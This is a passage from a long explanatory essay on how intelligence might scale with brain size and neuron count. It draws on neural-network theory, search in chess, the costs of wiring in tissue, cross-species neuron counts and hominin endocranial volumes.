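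Adding columns side by side, the simplest way to enlarge a cortex, would therefore not bring the exponential advantage, though adding levels of hierarchy might. But a cortex also has loops, so it can pass a signal through the same circuit several times, and ten passes compute the same thing as ten identical layers. Since the tent network repeats one small module, a brain could in principle compute the network's function by running that module repeatedly, without growing.

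Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, strengthened the case for depth by proving that adding one layer to a network of any fixed depth of two or more can save exponentially many neurons. Earlier theorems compared two layers with three, or a fixed number of layers with a growing number. For a certain function of d inputs, the deeper network needs a width that grows only about as fast as d⁴, while the shallower network, with depth k, needs a width of more than 2^d/(2d(k−1)).

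The inputs in Safran's construction, however, are exponentially far from zero. Rescaling them to an ordinary range makes the function exponentially steep. Nobody knows whether the theorem holds for gentler functions, and a proof under sufficiently mild conditions would also settle problems about logic circuits that have been open for decades. Safran cites a contrasting result by Hsu and colleagues, who showed that if the inputs are spread evenly over a cube and the function changes at a limited rate, a depth-two network with a manageable number of units can approximate it to any fixed accuracy. The exponential savings therefore depend on very steep functions or unusual inputs, and it isn't clear how much of perception or reasoning involves either.

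### What trained networks use

Even when a network can represent a function, there may be no practical way to find the right weights. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) proves that standard learning algorithms can't learn functions of Telgarsky's kind, even when the network is deep enough to represent them.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, counted the regions in networks before, during and after training. For networks with random starting weights, they proved an upper limit on the average number of regions that depends on the total number of neurons and not on how many layers contain them. When there are many more neurons than inputs, their estimate is

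(number of neurons)^n / n!

where n is the number of inputs. A network with three layers of 32 neurons has 96 in all, so with two inputs it should have 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The theoretical ceiling is 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

They then trained this network to memorise random points with random yes-or-no labels, a task for which more regions would help. The number of regions rose during training, but never beyond a small multiple of 4,608. When there was too much to memorise, training failed and the extra regions never appeared. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the starting weights made little difference.

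A neuron creates many regions only if its input crosses its threshold many times, which requires either very large swings in the input or very well coordinated weights. Either is rare with random starting weights and remains rare after ordinary training. In their earlier *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), the same pair estimated that each neuron adds a constant number of regions along a line through the inputs. Montúfar and colleagues had noted that small changes to the special weights preserve the regions. The chance of getting such weights is therefore above zero, but it may be tiny.

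These findings cover small, simple networks, and the experiments counted regions only along lines and flat slices. The formula also allows large gains when a network has many inputs. Doubling the neurons gives four times as many regions with two inputs, but about a thousand times as many with ten. This growth still follows a power law, and a wide, shallow network would gain just as much. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help mainly by making networks easier to train.

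### Why more neurons might help with reasoning

An IQ test may allow a minute to complete an unfamiliar visual pattern. In *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander asks how 150 billion neurons could help with that more than 100 billion. He considers the idea that a bigger brain simply stores more old puzzles to compare with the new one, but rejects it because a gifted beginner will still do better than someone who has practised on thousands of puzzles and has more of them in memory.

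Alexander's preferred explanation is crowding. Brains and artificial networks have to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron takes part in several concepts, and the concepts interfere with one another. Adding neurons reduces the interference. He suggests that a person solving a puzzle has to explore many possible answers before the brain's representation of the problem degrades into noise. Cleaner representations would last longer and make the search more accurate.

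In a simple model, each concept is a random pattern across N neurons, and k concepts are active at once. The typical interference with any one of them, as a share of its own signal, is about √(k/N). With ten active concepts, interference is about 10% for 1,000 neurons and 7% for 2,000. Doubling the neurons removes less than a third of the interference, or allows twice as many active concepts at the same level of interference. The total number of concepts could grow much faster, because a large network has room for an enormous number of patterns that barely overlap. But each concept also needs connections that determine when it becomes active, so the total is still limited by how much the synapses can store.

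A friend whom Alexander quotes adds that a network may learn by weighing many guesses at once and gradually favouring those that work. If the network is far too small, it can't represent the right guess. If it is barely large enough, the right guess overlaps with wrong ones, and improving on one problem can worsen performance on another. Extra capacity makes room for many nearly right guesses, so the network is more likely to find one.

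This is a plausible account of why size helps, but both writers offer it as speculation, and neither estimates how much ability an extra neuron brings. If the guesses were independent, extra guesses alone would bring linear returns at best, and diminishing ones as success became likely. If each guess has a 1% chance of solving a puzzle, 50 guesses will solve it about 39% of the time, 100 guesses 63% and 200 guesses 87%. On a much harder puzzle, where the chance of success is small, doubling the guesses roughly doubles that chance.

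### Wolfram on what a larger brain could grasp

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram asks what a larger brain could understand. He starts from computational irreducibility, the idea that for many systems the only general way to find out what happens is to work through every step. Brains cope because the world also contains regularities that let them skip steps. A person can catch a ball, for example, without calculating the motion of its atoms. Wolfram thinks that concepts and scientific laws are shortcuts of this kind, and that a larger brain could hold more of them.

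Human languages have around 30,000 common words, whereas artificial networks can easily form millions of internal concepts. A larger brain might have single words for things that people now need phrases to describe. Its speech would be faster but more rigid, and the vocabulary would take longer to learn. Adults can keep about five to seven items in working memory, and with more room they could follow more deeply nested sentences. They might also notice analogies between fields that no one person has time to master. Wolfram suggests that a larger brain might also control machines more finely. People learned to fly helicopters by hand, but they could not control quadcopters until digital controllers handled most of the flying.

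Wolfram also sees limits that a larger brain would not remove. No finite brain could find a shortcut where none exists. A larger brain with the same basic design would still have a single thread of thought, because threads that branch and merge would require a different architecture. It would probably reach decisions more slowly, since it would have more information to combine. Better teaching has also been enough to make some ideas accessible that once seemed to require a better brain. Wolfram has seen this with abstract programming methods, which became familiar over several decades while brains stayed the same.

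Wolfram thus predicts that larger networks will gain new abilities, but he gives no curve relating ability to size. He says that artificial networks have passed a series of thresholds as they grew, which could fit almost any of the four kinds of returns. His one rough figure for storage is that a network can remember a few times as many tokens, or pieces of text, as it has weights, which is a linear relationship. The limits he describes are less certain than he makes them sound, because they rest partly on his own Principle of Computational Equivalence, a broad conjecture that most systems above a low threshold can perform equally sophisticated computations. The limits also apply only to what a brain can grasp unaided, since anyone with a computer can run a calculation that has no shortcut and read off the result.

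### Searching through possibilities

Where a thinker knows no shortcut, the alternative is to search, and search can have very poor returns. If every step offers b options, looking d steps ahead means examining b^d sequences. With enough computation to examine C sequences, the search reaches a depth of

d = ln C / ln b

Suppose a chess program considers six plausible moves at each turn and can examine a billion sequences, which lets it search between 11 and 12 turns ahead. Searching one turn further takes six times as much computation, and two turns further takes 36 times as much, so search depth grows with the logarithm of computation.

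*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses chess to present the argument against rapid gains from computing power, although Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expects very large gains himself. When engineers give an unchanged chess program exponentially more computing power, its search depth rises linearly, and its Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, rises approximately linearly too. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points, whether both are beginners or both are masters. If most problems resemble chess, even a vastly larger machine would be only somewhat better at them.

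The shape of the returns depends on the scale, though. Elo is logarithmic, since each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If each doubling of computation added 60 points, the returns would be logarithmic in Elo, but each doubling would also multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by 1.41, which is a power law with an exponent of about ½. Neither measure gives exponential returns. The odds would grow exponentially only if the Elo rating rose in direct proportion to computation.

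Yudkowsky replies that the chess curve holds only while the program stays the same. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed 11.8 billion operations per second and had a rating of around 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on a desktop processor with about a fifth of that power, so better methods can make up for a lot of missing hardware. A program that recognises good moves has a smaller b in the formula. If it needs to consider only three moves per turn instead of six, it can look almost 19 turns ahead with the same billion sequences. A larger cortex might likewise learn better judgement instead of searching faster, but the chess curve does not show how much judgement improves with size.

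Yudkowsky lists other processes with different curves. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially while progress, in his view, has not. Chip makers have also invested exponentially more, but the power of their chips grew faster than the investment. He concludes that no single "grand law" covers the returns to every kind of mental or computing effort, and proposes modeling what causes each curve. He is unusually cautious about size, calling it an investment "about which I think I know relatively little".

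His objection means that chess doesn't prove that a larger cortex would have logarithmic returns, any more than the growth of computer chips proves that the returns would be exponential. The search argument applies most strongly to problems with many options at each step and few clues about which are good.

### What size costs in tissue and in a computer

The discussion so far has left out the burden of connecting extra neurons, which becomes serious in living tissue. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes how the problems reinforce one another as brains grow. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which are further apart. The axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, have to be longer, so signals take more time to arrive. A signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

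Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40% faster. If a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape, distances within it grow by 26%. A long axon would then have to be about 59% wider to keep its delay constant. Allowing for its extra length, it would use twice as much energy and take up more than three times as much space, which would push everything else further apart. In real brains, axons do thicken as brain size increases, but too little to prevent longer delays.

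As brains get larger, the white matter, which consists mostly of axons, grows faster than the grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies. Communication already uses four fifths of the energy spent in the human cortex. Larger brains save wiring by grouping neurons into dense local modules with few long-distance links. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that some of the specialised areas in large brains are a response to this wiring problem rather than a sign of greater intelligence. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist who studies how neurons encode information, thinks it "very likely" that adding brain cells brings diminishing returns.

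Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, and primates have gained a lot this way. But axons can't shrink much further. Their signals depend on tiny channels in the cell membrane that sometimes open by accident, and in a very thin axon, one such opening can set off a false spike. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

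A simulation escapes some of these limits completely, while others return in a different form:

| Limit in tissue | What happens in a simulation |
|---|---|
| Wiring fills a growing share of the brain | Simulated axons take up no space, but every synapse needs computer memory |
| Signals take longer to cross a larger brain | The programmer can choose the delays, but the computer has to carry spikes between more processors |
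| Each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others | The programmer can add connections, and pays for each one in memory and computation |
| Signalling uses most of the energy | Food is no longer a limit, but moving data uses electricity |
| Very thin axons misfire | The problem disappears unless the programmer includes it |

Dense connection is the hardest of these to achieve. If each of the 16 billion neurons in a human cortex connected to all the others, there would be about 2.6 × 10²⁰ connections. Storing them at one byte each would take more than 250 million terabytes. A simulated cortex would therefore have to be sparsely connected too, although its designer could choose the connections more freely than evolution could.

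Distance matters again when the designer wants the cortex to be both large and fast. Suppose the shortest delay between distant neurons in the model is one millisecond. At the speed of a living brain, the computer then has a millisecond to deliver each spike, enough time for light to travel 300 kilometres. Hawkins and Blakeslee imagined a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person. It would have only a billionth of a second, enough for light to travel 30 centimetres. If the processors filled a hall 100 metres across, the speed of light would limit the simulation to about 3,000 times the speed of a living brain, and real network equipment would slow it further. The designer could avoid this limit by lengthening the delays between distant regions in the model, but those regions would then be slow to communicate, as they are in an elephant's brain.

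## Brain size and ability across species

Elephants have the slow signals of a large brain but no obvious intellectual advantage over people. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) reported that an elephant's brain weighs 4.5 to 5 kilograms, three to four times as much as a human's. If intelligence depended only on brain mass, elephants and the larger whales would be the most intelligent animals. Biologists who think size is important have therefore looked for a better way to measure it, first by allowing for body size and later by counting neurons.

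### Brain size relative to the body

The simplest correction expresses brain weight as a percentage of body weight. *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* gives 1.86% for human males, 1.25% for bottlenose dolphins and 0.4% for chimpanzees. But a shrew's brain reaches 10%. Brain mass rises more slowly than body mass, so small animals tend to have higher percentages.

In the late 1960s the neuroscientist Harry Jerison devised the encephalization quotient (EQ) to remove this bias. It divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass typical of a mammal of its weight. With both masses in grams, the usual formula is

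EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

For a 5-tonne elephant, 5,000,000^(2/3) is about 29,200, so the formula predicts a brain of about 3,500 grams. A real brain of 4,600 grams gives an EQ of 1.3. For a 65-kilogram person, the formula predicts a brain of 194 grams, so a real brain of 1,350 grams gives an EQ of 7.

EQ is popular largely because it ranks humans first by a wide margin. It is based on the idea that a body needs a certain amount of brain to run it and that the rest is free for thinking. In Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019), Scott Alexander doubts this, since an elephant has as many limbs as a mouse and moves them on much the same principles. EQ also ranks some species in the wrong order. Capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas, but *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that gorillas have greater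 cognitive abilities.

Another weakness is that EQ can change while the brain stays the same. If a species halves its body mass, its EQ rises by 59%. *Why big brains?* cites evidence that the brains of carnivores have lagged behind their bodies in evolution, so a high EQ may partly reflect a recent decrease in body mass. *Whatever you want* reports that body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates, which means EQ ranks primates by the small remainder.

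Deaner and colleagues (2007) tested which brain measure best predicted general ability across many kinds of non-human primate. Their ability estimates combined results from published experiments such as reversal learning, where the rewarded choice switches and the animal has to switch too. Overall brain size, not EQ, was the best predictor. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* calls this counterintuitive, because larger bodies do seem to take up some processing capacity, so of two species with equal-sized brains, the one with the smaller body should have the advantage. Body size may still matter among primates. *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* also found that brain size was associated with test performance, but its statistical models included body mass.

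*The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* suggests that absolute size might matter most because a growing cortex has to reorganise into more separate modules. A measure that corrects for body size would hide this change. If this explanation is right, some of the benefit that researchers attribute to size comes from reorganisation, and an engineer who only repeated the same circuit would not get that part.

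### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

Two brains of equal mass can contain very different numbers of neurons. Researchers traditionally estimated the number by cutting the brain into thin slices, counting cells at a sample of sites under a microscope and extrapolating to the whole brain. This is difficult in a large brain, because neurons are much denser in some places than in others.

In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a different method, the isotropic fractionator, which turns the tissue into a uniform liquid before anyone counts. Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, applied it to half of a whale's brain:

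1. They cut the tissue into blocks, 148 of them from the cortex, and weighed each one.
2. They ground each block in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei floating in the liquid. Each cell has one nucleus.
3. They stained the DNA so that the nuclei glowed, shook the liquid until it was even, and counted the nuclei in four tiny samples. The average density times the volume of liquid gives the number of cells.
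4. They added an antibody that attaches to a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei to find what share carried it.

If a block yields 100 millilitres of liquid with a million nuclei per millilitre, and 10% of the nuclei carry the label, the block had 10 million neurons.

Counts made this way changed the ranking of species, because neurons become much sparser as the cortex grows in most mammals, but only slightly sparser in primates. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues fit a power law to each group, in which cortical mass rises as the number of neurons to the power 1.58 in other mammals and 1.09 in primates. A cortex with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 38 times as heavy in a typical non-primate mammal, but only about 12 times as heavy in a primate. A primate with a cortex as heavy as the minke whale's would have about 36 billion cortical neurons, compared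 with the whale's 3.2 billion.

| Species | Brain mass (grams) | Cortical neurons (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 |
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 |
| Giraffe | 700 | 1.7 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 |

A giraffe's brain is more than seven times as heavy as a rhesus monkey's, but the two have the same number of cortical neurons. Humans rank first in number of cortical neurons, without any correction for body size. Alexander writes that the resulting ranking of animals "really beautifully matches our intuitive perceptions" of their intelligence.

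Intuitive perceptions are weak evidence, though, and direct tests of neuron counts are rare. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, know of only one study that compared measured neuron counts with behaviour and also accounted for similarities between related species. In that study, Sol and colleagues found that bird species with more neurons in the pallium, the bird equivalent of the cortex, more often found new ways to feed in the wild. But relative measures predicted this innovation as well as absolute ones, and *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports the same association for brain size, both absolute and relative. The evidence from birds therefore doesn't clearly favour neuron counts over the older measures.

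Caspar and colleagues also found that body mass accounts for about 80% of the variation in neuron counts across mammals and about 90% across primates. Humans and ravens both have roughly the number of neurons expected for animals of their weight in their groups. As with brain mass, some of the extra neurons in larger animals may therefore serve the larger body. Body mass still leaves large differences unexplained. A gorilla, for example, is heavier than a person but has only about half as many cortical neurons.

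Caspar and colleagues wrote their paper in response to Herculano-Houzel, who in 2023 estimated neuron counts for *Tyrannosaurus rex* from the size of its braincase and suggested that it shared important mental abilities with monkeys. They argue that the link between neurons and ability is real but too noisy to support such an inference, even if the counts were reliable, which they are not for fossils.

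### One test for 36 species

MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks, which Beran (2015) describes in *The comparative science of "self-control"*. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at one end. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one. The animal passes if it still goes round to the end, and fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal gets used to finding food in one place and then watches the experimenter move the food to another. It fails if it searches the old place.

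Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and the great apes did best. Relative brain size had no significant effect across the whole sample, though it helped predict performance among the primates.

In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) point out that 23 of the 36 species were primates and only seven were birds. Each animal had ten trials on the cylinder task but only one on the A-not-B task, which nine species did not take. The findings on brain size held only for the cylinder task. Kabadayi and colleagues agree with Beran that neither task measures self-control in the usual sense of giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. The cylinder task only requires an animal to hold back one unhelpful movement.

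The scores of individual species also do not rise consistently with brain size. Coyotes passed 95% of their cylinder trials and grey wolves 77%, although wolves' brains are about 50% larger. Capuchins scored 96%, and rhesus monkeys, which have larger brains, scored 80%. Chimpanzees scored 100%, so an animal with a larger brain could not have scored higher.

A recent re-analysis raises doubts about whether such tasks measure a single ability. In *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) tested whether scores on five inhibition tasks were correlated across a set of primates that had done all five. The tasks fell into two groups, one with the A-not-B task and waiting for a delayed reward, and the other with two transparent-barrier tasks and a task with an empty middle cup. Dunbar and Shultz also cite comparative evidence that inhibition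 correlates with brain size in primates but perhaps not in other mammals or birds. If so, MacLean's result for 36 species applies mainly to primates.

### Birds, which have no layered cortex

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago. The neurons in a bird's pallium are packed extremely densely, and they form clusters rather than the six-layered sheet and columns of the mammalian cortex. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (Estienne et al., 2024) reports that parrot and songbird brains contain, on average, twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Birds are therefore a natural test of whether ability depends on the cortical design or only on the number of neurons.

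Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws.

| Species | Cylinder trials passed | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Bonobo | 95% | 341 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |

Jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a small songbird also performed well. Brain volume fails to predict scores across birds and mammals together. But among the ten bird species for which Kabadayi and colleagues had data, those with larger brains tended to score better.

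Neuron density explains only part of the birds' success. The rook, a close relative of the raven, has about 1.5 billion neurons in its whole brain, whereas a chimpanzee has 6 to 7 billion in its cortex alone. The gap between crows and apes is about 25-fold in brain size and somewhat over fourfold in neurons, yet the crows match the apes on this task.

They may have had an advantage, since all of them had encountered transparent objects before. Four of the seven bird species in MacLean's experiment improved over their ten trials, which suggests they were still learning what a see-through wall is. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* examines whether the cylinder task is a poor way to measure their self-control.

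In AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), Tegan McCaslin tried to compare birds and primates on more than one task. She chose two primate-bird pairs with matching whole-brain neuron counts. Squirrel monkeys and macaws have a little over 3 billion neurons, while owl monkeys and grey parrots have about half that. She collected published descriptions of how these animals behave in the wild, removed clues to which were birds, and asked online workers to rate how cognitively complex each behaviour seemed. The final analysis used the answers of 77 workers who had understood the instructions.

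Although neither primates nor birds came out ahead overall, the two larger-brained groups, squirrel monkeys and macaws, outscored the two smaller-brained ones. Nearly all of that difference came from tool use, where squirrel monkeys and macaws were level with each other and beat the other two by more than 3.5 points. Raters saw no significant differences in care of the young. In navigation and choice of shelter, the primates beat the birds, and owl monkeys outscored macaws despite having smaller brains.

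So the result depends heavily on the tool-use scores, which rest partly on a lack of reports. McCaslin found no account of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools, and scored both as if they never do. But grey parrots use tools in captivity, and field researchers have studied both animals less than they have studied squirrel monkeys. The raters were not experts, and nobody has validated the method on species whose ranking is better known. AI Impacts concludes only that the survey "weakly supports" similar ability at similar neuron counts, while Alexander treats it as much stronger evidence.

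Even so, crows and parrots can do things that few mammals can, without a layered cortex. The layered sheet therefore can't be the only workable design, although the two designs aren't wholly independent. Both rely heavily on a type of excitatory neuron inherited from an early vertebrate. We can't tell from birds whether their design would keep working at larger sizes. Their brains may have stayed small because birds need to fly, or because the design itself has an upper limit.

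### Elephants and whales

An African elephant has far more neurons than a human, but around 250 billion of them are in the cerebellum and only 5.6 billion in the cortex. That is about 45 cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, compared with about four in most mammals. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues mention trunk control and communication by very low sounds as possible reasons. If only cortical neurons matter for intelligence, elephants don't contradict the idea that more neurons bring more intelligence, but this is a convenient choice of what to count. AI Impacts notes that the human cerebellum seems to have some role in thinking as well as in movement.

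Whales are harder to explain. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated from brain slices that ten long-finned pilot whales had an average of 37.2 billion neocortical neurons, almost twice the human number. In *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019) concluded that the orca has more cortical neurons than any other mammal. The figure usually quoted for the orca is about 43 billion. If ability rose with the number of cortical neurons, both animals should be more intelligent than people, and nothing in their known behaviour suggests that they are.

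The most direct reply is that the counts are too high. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved cortical tissue from the minke whale and found a quarter of the 12.8 billion neurons that earlier researchers had estimated from slices. They predict only about 3 billion cortical neurons for the short-finned pilot whale and 4.7 billion for the orca, based on the relation between brain mass and neurons in whales' closest land relatives. They attribute the older figures to sparse sampling. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, and Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198, so each neuron in the Mortensen sample stood for nearly 190 million.

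Sparse sampling can't be the whole explanation. With 198 neurons, the random error should be only about 7%, and the estimates for all ten pilot whales fell between 29 and 46 billion. Something would have to bias the estimates upwards consistently, by a factor of about twelve. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues identify one upward bias in Ridgway's earlier work, which took a plain average over the layers of the cortex and ignored how thick and empty the outermost one is. The 2019 orca figures use the same kind of average. But even if that layer made up a third of the orca's cortex, the densities Ridgway and colleagues report for the other layers would still average around 10,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, about four times the density in the minke whale.

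The new count has weaknesses too. It comes from one whale and relies on the antibody to label every neuron. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that both methods give similar numbers for the other cells in the minke cortex. This suggests that the grinding destroyed few nuclei, but it doesn't test whether the antibody labeled every neuron. If the antibody had missed 9.6 billion neurons, they would have been counted as other cells, raising that count of 133 billion by less than a tenth, which is too little to notice.

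The lower figures still seem more likely. They fit a pattern that holds across dozens of mammals, and in other species the dissolving method has agreed with careful counts from slices. Caspar and colleagues once cited the high whale counts as evidence against neuron counting, but withdrew the argument after the minke result. Counting the neurons of a second whale, preferably an orca, would help more than further debate about the old slices.

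Another reply accepts the high counts but argues that each of a whale's neurons contributes less to intelligence. In a review that Alexander quotes, Dicke and Roth found that the best predictor of intelligence among mammals combines the number of cortical neurons with how densely they are packed and how fast signals travel between them. Whales and elephants have low packing density and slow signals. The minke whale's cortical neurons also have fewer branches and fewer synaptic spines than a giraffe's. All of them contain a protein that may generate heat, compared with only about 35% of cortical neurons in related land mammals. These may be good explanations, but if a neuron's contribution to ability varies this much between species, a neuron count alone can't predict ability.

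Others point to the whale's body. An animal without hands can't make a spear or light a fire, so some of its abilities might leave no trace. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, object more broadly to treating the cortex or pallium as an "onboard computer" that works apart from the senses and movement and differs between species mainly in capacity. But the lack of hands explains less than it seems to, because crows can handle objects with a beak and elephants with a trunk.

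Tests made for primates may also miss what whales do well. Researchers haven't agreed on how whales rank against apes. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues place them between monkeys and great apes, but they infer this from the neuron count, so their ranking can't be used as evidence that the count predicts ability.

### Insects and octopuses

At the other extreme, a honeybee has only about a million neurons in its brain, while a rhesus monkey has about 1,700 times as many in its cortex alone. Yet bees tell their nestmates the direction and distance of food by dancing, and they can learn to choose a pattern because it matches one they have just seen. The dance is largely inborn and has one narrow use, but bees learn the matching and can apply it to new patterns. Caspar and colleagues note that some fishes also show abilities that researchers once associated with large-brained animals such as primates.

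Such cases show that an impressive feat may need few neurons, so we can't tell from a single task how much brain an animal has or needs. Size may still matter, since a monkey can learn a much wider range of things than a bee can.

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, many of them outside the central brain. In the discussion below his post, Alexander estimates that octopuses rank with ferrets if one counts their neurons the same way as other animals', or with dogs if one treats the whole nervous system as cortex. The second ranking fits their behaviour better, but he admits that choosing it for that reason is "kind of cheating".

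### The shape of the curve

The evidence for some positive relation is fairly good. Among primates and among birds, species with larger brains tend to score better, and ranking mammals by cortical neuron count puts most of them in a plausible order of ability. Alexander went further and suggested that AI systems that work as animal brains do would gain ability "linearly-ish" with computing power. His evidence is this ranking of species and the fact that birds and primates with similar neuron counts seem equally able. Neither shows that the relation is linear, because any rising curve would rank the species the same way, and two animals with equal counts give only one point on the curve.

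To tell the curves apart, one would need to know how far apart the species are. A mouse has about 13 million cortical neurons by Mumford's figure, a rhesus monkey 1.7 billion and a chimpanzee about 6.5 billion. If the mouse's ability is 0% and the chimpanzee's is 100%, each kind of return puts the monkey somewhere different:

| Returns to cortical neurons | Monkey's position between mouse and chimpanzee |
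|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 78% |
| Linear | 26% |
| Exponential, 10% more ability per billion neurons | 20% |
| Exponential, ability doubles per billion neurons | 3% |

No test measures all three animals on a scale with equal units, so nobody knows the true figure. But a steep exponential looks wrong, because it puts monkeys almost level with mice, and monkeys can do many of the tasks that researchers give to chimpanzees. A gentle exponential is so close to a straight line over this range that the data could not distinguish the two.

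The little evidence available points towards diminishing returns. AI Impacts analysed laboratory tests on primates and found that the tests reliably showed a difference between two species only when one had about twice as many neurons as the other. That would fit logarithmic returns, but it is a rough rule from noisy tests, and percentage scores flatten near the top even if the underlying ability keeps rising.

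None of these comparisons shows exponential growth, but they can't rule it out at larger sizes. If the lower whale counts are right, no living animal has more cortical neurons than a person, so the comparisons don't include cortices as large as those Hawkins and Kurzweil have in mind.

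## What human evolution shows about returns to brain size

People who expect a cortex above human size to be much more intelligent often point to the evolution of the human brain. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts. A modest increase in size therefore seems to have brought an enormous gain, and another might do the same. Kurzweil makes this kind of argument when he points to the large human forehead.

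### Three times the brain

Brains rarely fossilise, but the space inside a skull gives a close estimate of their volume. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, compiled measurements for the hominins, which are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. The chimpanzee range below comes from *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers*.

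| Group | Lived | Average volume (ml) | Range (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | 405 | 307–461 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3 million years ago | 446 | 387–550 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 to 0.1 million years ago | 959 | 780–1,225 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 years ago | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 |
| Neanderthals | until 40,000 years ago | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 |
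| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | 50,000 to 12,000 years ago | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | today | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 |
| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 years ago | 512 | 465–560 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 years ago | 426 | one skull |

The *Australopithecus* average is based on only four skulls and the *Homo naledi* average on only two. People today have about 3.3 times the brain volume of a chimpanzee, but only about 2.5 times as many cortical neurons.

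Suppose a person is a thousand times as able as a chimpanzee, on some scale, and brain size alone accounts for the difference. If ability grows as a power of brain size, the exponent is about 5.8, and the next thousandfold gain would take a brain of about 4,400 ml. If it grows exponentially with brain size, 2,250 ml would be enough. A single jump in ability somewhere between ape and human would fit these two data points just as well, and would imply no further gain from a larger brain.

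### Size and design changed together

Yudkowsky writes that the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains "tells us very little". He thinks most of the difference between the species is almost certainly algorithmic, meaning that it lies in the procedures a brain runs and not in the amount of tissue. Strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if scaling up an *Australopithecus* brain by four had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner.

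Brain size seems fairly easy to change. The average human brain has become about 11% smaller since the late Ice Age. (Tattersall and colleagues give 12.7%, which is the difference as a share of today's smaller volume.) National Geographic's *The Surprising Upside of Having a Little Neanderthal DNA* (2026) describes a gene variant inherited from Neanderthals that is associated with a smaller occipital lobe, the region at the back of the brain that processes vision. About 20% of people with European ancestry carry it, according to Hashemi's *A Gene Variant Inherited From Neanderthals Might Affect Modern Humans' Brain Size* (2026). But Neanderthals had larger occipital lobes than we do, so one variant is a poor predictor of the whole region's size.

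The slow pace of human evolution is only weak evidence that design was the obstacle. Larger brains need more food and make childbirth harder, which could have held back the increase in brain size even if the design was ready.

The fossil record counts against the pessimistic view that every step in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. Yudkowsky points out that evolution from *Australopithecus* to humans did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size, even though the brain also had to accommodate five million years of better algorithms. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because an increase of 3.3 times is only 1.7 doublings, and under logarithmic returns each doubling can add a large amount of intelligence. The record rules out only tiny gains per doubling, and only for growth that came with improvements in design.

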